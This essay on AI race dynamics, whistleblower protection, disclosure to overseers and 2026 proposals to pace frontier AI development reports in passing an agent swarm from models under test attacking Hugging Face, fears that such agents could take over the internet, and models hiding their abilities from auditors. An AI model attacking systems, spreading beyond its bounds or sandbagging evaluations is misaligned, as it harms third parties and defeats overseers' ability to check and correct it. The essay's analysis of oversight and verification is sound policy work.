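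SB 53's protections change this calculation little unless she is confident of winning in court. The state's $10,000 fine is tiny compared with the $200 million the firm would gain by launching early. Double back pay under the federal bill would help more, but a lawsuit could take years and other developers might hesitate to hire her.

Shares give a company less leverage over its staff once they can sell them. Employees of a listed company such as Anthropic can generally sell their vested shares once any restrictions from the offering end, whereas a private company can control when its staff sell. At either kind of company, employees who are dismissed usually lose their unvested shares.

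Loyalty can keep people quiet, especially if they believe a less careful rival would benefit from a scandal. It can also lead them to speak up, as when the three dismissed researchers appealed to OpenAI's own mission. Some insiders resign instead. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a September 2026 Semafor report that a departing Anthropic researcher had largely motivated senators of both parties to negotiate an AI safety bill. Resigning publicly can draw attention to a danger, but it also ends the person's access to new evidence.

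Evidence from other industries suggests that insiders expose a meaningful share of serious wrongdoing and often suffer for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees made about 17% of the detections, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed. This rate may not apply to ordinary complaints, since the sample contains only large frauds that became public. Employees who stayed anonymous may also have fared better.

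Surveys cover more ordinary reports, but their results are unstable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, found that 44% of American workers who reported misconduct in 2017 said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020 the figure was 79%. Such a large jump in three years suggests that the results may depend on the survey's methods or on what people count as retaliation.

It is harder to say how often a report leads to action. Koivula and Koch note that the SEC's whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. In the 2023 financial year, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and paid awards to 68 people. Fewer than one tip in 200 may therefore earn an award, though this is a crude comparison, because awards come years after the tips and only large cases qualify.

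Money seems to encourage reports. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, US law often lets whistleblowers keep part of what the government recovers. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers such a reward, and it would be hard to design one for reports of a reckless but lawful launch, because there would be no fine to share.

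Rewards would also attract opportunists, and some insiders already have reasons to exaggerate, such as a missed promotion or a new job with a rival. A grievance is a reason to check a report, but people with grievances are often the ones willing to talk. If the head of testing had fallen out with the product manager, an overseer could discount her view of his character and still ask the firm for the 10 June draft.

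## When openness slows a race and when it speeds one up

If a journalist published the head of testing's account, the rival that planned to launch in July would learn that the firm's model was nearly ready and might cut its own tests to launch first. Information that helps an overseer can therefore make a race more dangerous, depending on what it reveals and to whom.

| What comes out | An overseer could | A rival could | The public could |
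|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as what an unreleased model can do | Prepare for the danger or delay the launch | Work out how close the race is | Judge whether the risk is acceptable |
| Safety practice, such as which tests a company ran | Check the company's promises | Copy the method, or do less and move faster | Compare companies |
| Intentions, such as the date of the next training run | Step in beforehand | Hold back too, or try to get there first | Object in time |

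### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team receives a random capability x, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

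A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows any team's capability, even its own. If both have safety level s and one lowers its own by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which raises its expected payoff by seε/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e). Here that is 1, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

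If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a level of caution s = x/(1 + e), which here is half its capability. Weaker teams are therefore less cautious, but a weak team wins only when its rival is even weaker, which limits the average risk of disaster to 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. With e at 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose, so it would drop every precaution if that would win the race. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level no higher than its lead. A leader with a capability of 1.5 then faces very different risks depending on its rival:

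| | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster if the rival is at 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| Risk of disaster if the rival is at 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible races | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of capabilities makes a lopsided race safer and a close race much more dangerous. The second effect is larger here, but the first can outweigh it. With milder rivalry (e = 0.5) and a smaller range of capabilities (µ = 0.5), the average risk is 67% if both teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when the teams know neither capability.

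Nobody in this model can inspect the teams, punish them or help them reach an agreement. The model is therefore an argument against telling rivals how close they are, but it offers little evidence on whether to tell a regulator.

### How much luck is left in the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that a lead only improves the odds. If two teams have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))). The larger m is, the more a lead improves the odds. When m is 0, each team has an even chance, and when m is infinite, the team with the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model.

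In the most dangerous case above, two bitter rivals (e = 1) know that they are almost equal. If they are exactly equal, the formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |
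| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

Rivals who know they are close in capability cut corners because a small sacrifice of safety could win the race. When luck matters more, the same sacrifice improves their odds less, and they quickly become more careful. Teams that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, since a weak team still suspects that it is behind. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer below that.

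Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one and developers can predict their progress. That probably applies to companies that improve their models by adding computing power in familiar ways. A race that depended on an unforeseen idea would be less decisive, so publishing capabilities would be less likely to backfire.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less persuasive than their mathematics. They suggest, for instance, that honest disclosure might have prevented the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth,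 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

They also consider races in which the losing side can cause a disaster, as a developer might if a test failed. This makes every race more dangerous, because each side's precautions then have less effect on its own safety. The attack on Hugging Face came from models being tested, so this version may fit AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

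### When proof of restraint removes a reason to race

Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. He had feared that Germany might be building a bomb, and proof that it was doing much less could have removed his reason to hurry.

In RAND's coordination game, a country facing a shared cost of 25 should hold back only if it is more than 64% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, so it would race. An inspector then gives the rival a check that a cautious rival always passes and a racing one passes 20% of the time. If the rival passes, the country's estimate rises to 83%, and it holds back. With a weaker check that a racing rival passes 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 62.5%, so the country still races, even if its rival is in fact cautious.

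Proof that a rival is careful about safety can also help slow a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, losing to a rival whose AI is certain to work is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0.5, losing to a fully careful rival is worth 0.5, but losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.2 is worth only 0.1 on average. A team therefore has less need to win when its rival is more careful. Proof makes no difference between bitter enemies (e = 1), because losing is worth nothing however careful the rival is.

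Proof of restraint does not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but it can help in a repeated one because each player learns sooner if the other has broken the agreement.

A developer may have to reveal its capability to prove its restraint. For example, the records it opens to show a rival that it has stopped training might also show how good its last model was. An intermediary could solve this by examining the records and telling the rival only whether the developer had stopped training.

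### What a developer would have to prove

A promise to slow down could cover training runs, the use of computing power, internal deployment or the pace of capability gains. An auditor with access inside a company can already check much of this, but it is much harder to check whether another country is keeping such a promise.

| Claim | Between companies | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| "We are not training a stronger model" | Auditors can examine computing records and interview staff | Satellites can find large data centres but cannot tell what the chips are computing |
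| "Most of our computing power serves customers" | Auditors can trace a sample of the work, but a "customer" might be producing training data for the company | There is no accepted method |
| "Our new model is not doing AI research" | Auditors can read the model's activity logs, but must decide which work counts | Inspectors or informants would be needed inside the company |
| "Our models are improving slowly" | Auditors can test unreleased models, which might hide their abilities | Outsiders can test public models but not secret ones |

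AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, gives the most detailed account of such checks. It suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company used its computing power if penalties were sufficiently harsh, though auditors with extensive access would be better. To catch a model that underperforms on purpose, auditors could train it further on research tasks and see whether hidden abilities emerged.

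The line between safety research and capability research is hard to police because most projects involve some of both. AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the work they count as safety research, which would largely avoid the problem. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The proposal therefore allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design.

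In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for states to check each other's AI training. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors could compare the copies with the training runs a country had declared. This would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were and could detect tampering. Counting data centres, as arms control inspectors count missiles, would not be enough, because one data centre may be serving customers while an identical one trains a more dangerous model.

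### Proposals to slow down in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so society had time to prepare. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop, but because OpenAI had an urgent security failure to fix, the pause is weak evidence that the company would stop if nothing had gone wrong.

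In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been helping to speed up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He called for embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

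Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told Oreskovic that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). A few days later, he wrote that OpenAI would not wait for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026).

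The two companies became more specific in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes perplexity as only part of the basis for the limits. That is sensible because a company can make a model much more capable after the stage of training that perplexity measures best.

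In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

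Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared safety standards. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Who would learn it | What binds the companies | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
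| Embedded evaluators | Safety practice, including during training | Evaluators, then the public with some redactions | Their own promises | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to match it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether a new model is already helping to build the next | Evaluators, if they check | Its own promise | Adopted as an experiment |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Its intentions | Everyone, including rivals | Its own promise | Announced |
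| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Whether companies observe the wait | A regulator | A law, if one passes | Proposed |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Capability, partly through perplexity | Not settled | Nothing yet | Proposed |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Computing use and capability; safety research | Auditors and government; the public | A law, if one passes | Proposed by outsiders |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the 14-day wait as far too short. He supposes that self-improving AI will need six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, roughly the time Amodei says he wants. The voluntary wait is thus useful mainly as a trial of the rule, and it could show whether evaluators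 can tell when a model is doing capability research.

The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic delayed for safety or for another reason, such as a shortage of chips. An evaluator inside the company could probably find out. Competitors also learn from the delay that they have six weeks to catch up, which would encourage restraint in a coordination game but reward racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

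Pachocki's measure carries the opposite danger, because if companies published the perplexity of their unreleased models, each could see exactly how close its rivals were. The theoretical models of information in races suggest sending the figures to an overseer instead. Companies would still learn a lot about one another from the products they sell, so keeping the figures secret could hide only the most recent part of a lead.

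### What the AI Futures plan would require

AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to set the pace of AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would require them to use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could use only 5,000 to improve its models, although some of the safety research would probably improve them too.

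Alternatively, companies could wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for research. The public would then usually get a model before the company used it to build a better one, whereas now the company uses it first.

AI Futures Project would ideally like a direct limit on the risk each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors. This would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. The project's example limit is about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, which it calls enormously high. With three companies at the limit, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30% in a year. The assessors' estimates would also be subjective, and companies would press them for low numbers.

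The plan is much stricter than anything the developers have adopted, and it would give auditors clear measures to check. According to the plan, the US government could impose a simple version almost immediately. That may be technically true, but Congress has not passed a law to do so.

### Objections to slowing down together

Companies should not be the only judges of their own restraint. An angry commenter quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting the government to protect them from Google, open models and Chinese rivals. The commenter gave no evidence of that motive, but the incentive exists, since a leading company may benefit from a freeze that keeps others behind it. Passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* are evidence against that motive. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance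 with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits.

So far, only reputation prevents Anthropic from ending its 14-day waits or OpenAI from abandoning its proposed limits. A regulator could make both binding, but governments have conflicts of interest too. AI Futures Project notes that a cap on computing use would apply equally to every company, whereas a government could use subjective risk ratings to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives developers reason to take that danger seriously.

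Foreign rivals could also continue while American companies waited. AI Futures Project replies that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can also restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls. These replies support a slowdown that uses up part of a lead, but not one that continues after the lead is gone.

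Chip controls can make a slowdown safer by keeping the United States well ahead of China, but they may increase hostility, which makes both sides less careful in the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. The United States also needs some way to learn what China is doing, or it cannot know when its lead is running out. Amodei mentions a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither country can use it to verify how fast the other is moving.

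An agreement among competitors to delay their products can resemble a cartel. Customers might get worse models or pay more, and companies that met to discuss safety could also learn about one another's prices and launch plans. Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so companies can coordinate, and Constantin reports that Europe has no authority they could ask for one. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expects that getting all the frontier developers to agree will be difficult anyway.

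A speed limit set by law would reduce the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing on a limit among themselves. They could still compete on price and service. Under the 70% rule, they would probably have more computing power to sell, which might lower prices. If companies need an antitrust waiver, it should cover only limits on training and the checks needed to enforce them.

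### What to publish and what to show only to overseers

The public should get the rules, the results of compliance checks and the reasons for any exemption. Otherwise people cannot tell whether a promised slowdown is real, and companies lose the assurance that their rivals are also holding back, which makes their own restraint worthwhile. Companies should also publish their safety methods so others can copy them. They should report their incidents too, leaving out details that would help attackers.

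Amodei describes another benefit of openness about safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to lead by example makes others race faster towards more powerful AI.

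Developers should tell overseers what their unreleased models can do, how much computing power each training run uses, and when they plan to run tests and launch models. Overseers need this information early enough to act, but rivals who saw it could work out how close the race is. Overseers could publish most of it once the models are on sale and the figures no longer reveal who is about to win. Outsiders could then check whether the overseers had been too lenient.

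The overseer should decide in advance what it will publish and when, and keep to that schedule whatever the figures show. Rivals who are far behind have less reason to gamble, but if the overseer announced a lead only when it was wide, rivals would soon realise that silence meant a close race. The overseer should depart from the schedule only when a model puts people in immediate danger. Those people need a warning even if a rival learns something useful from it.
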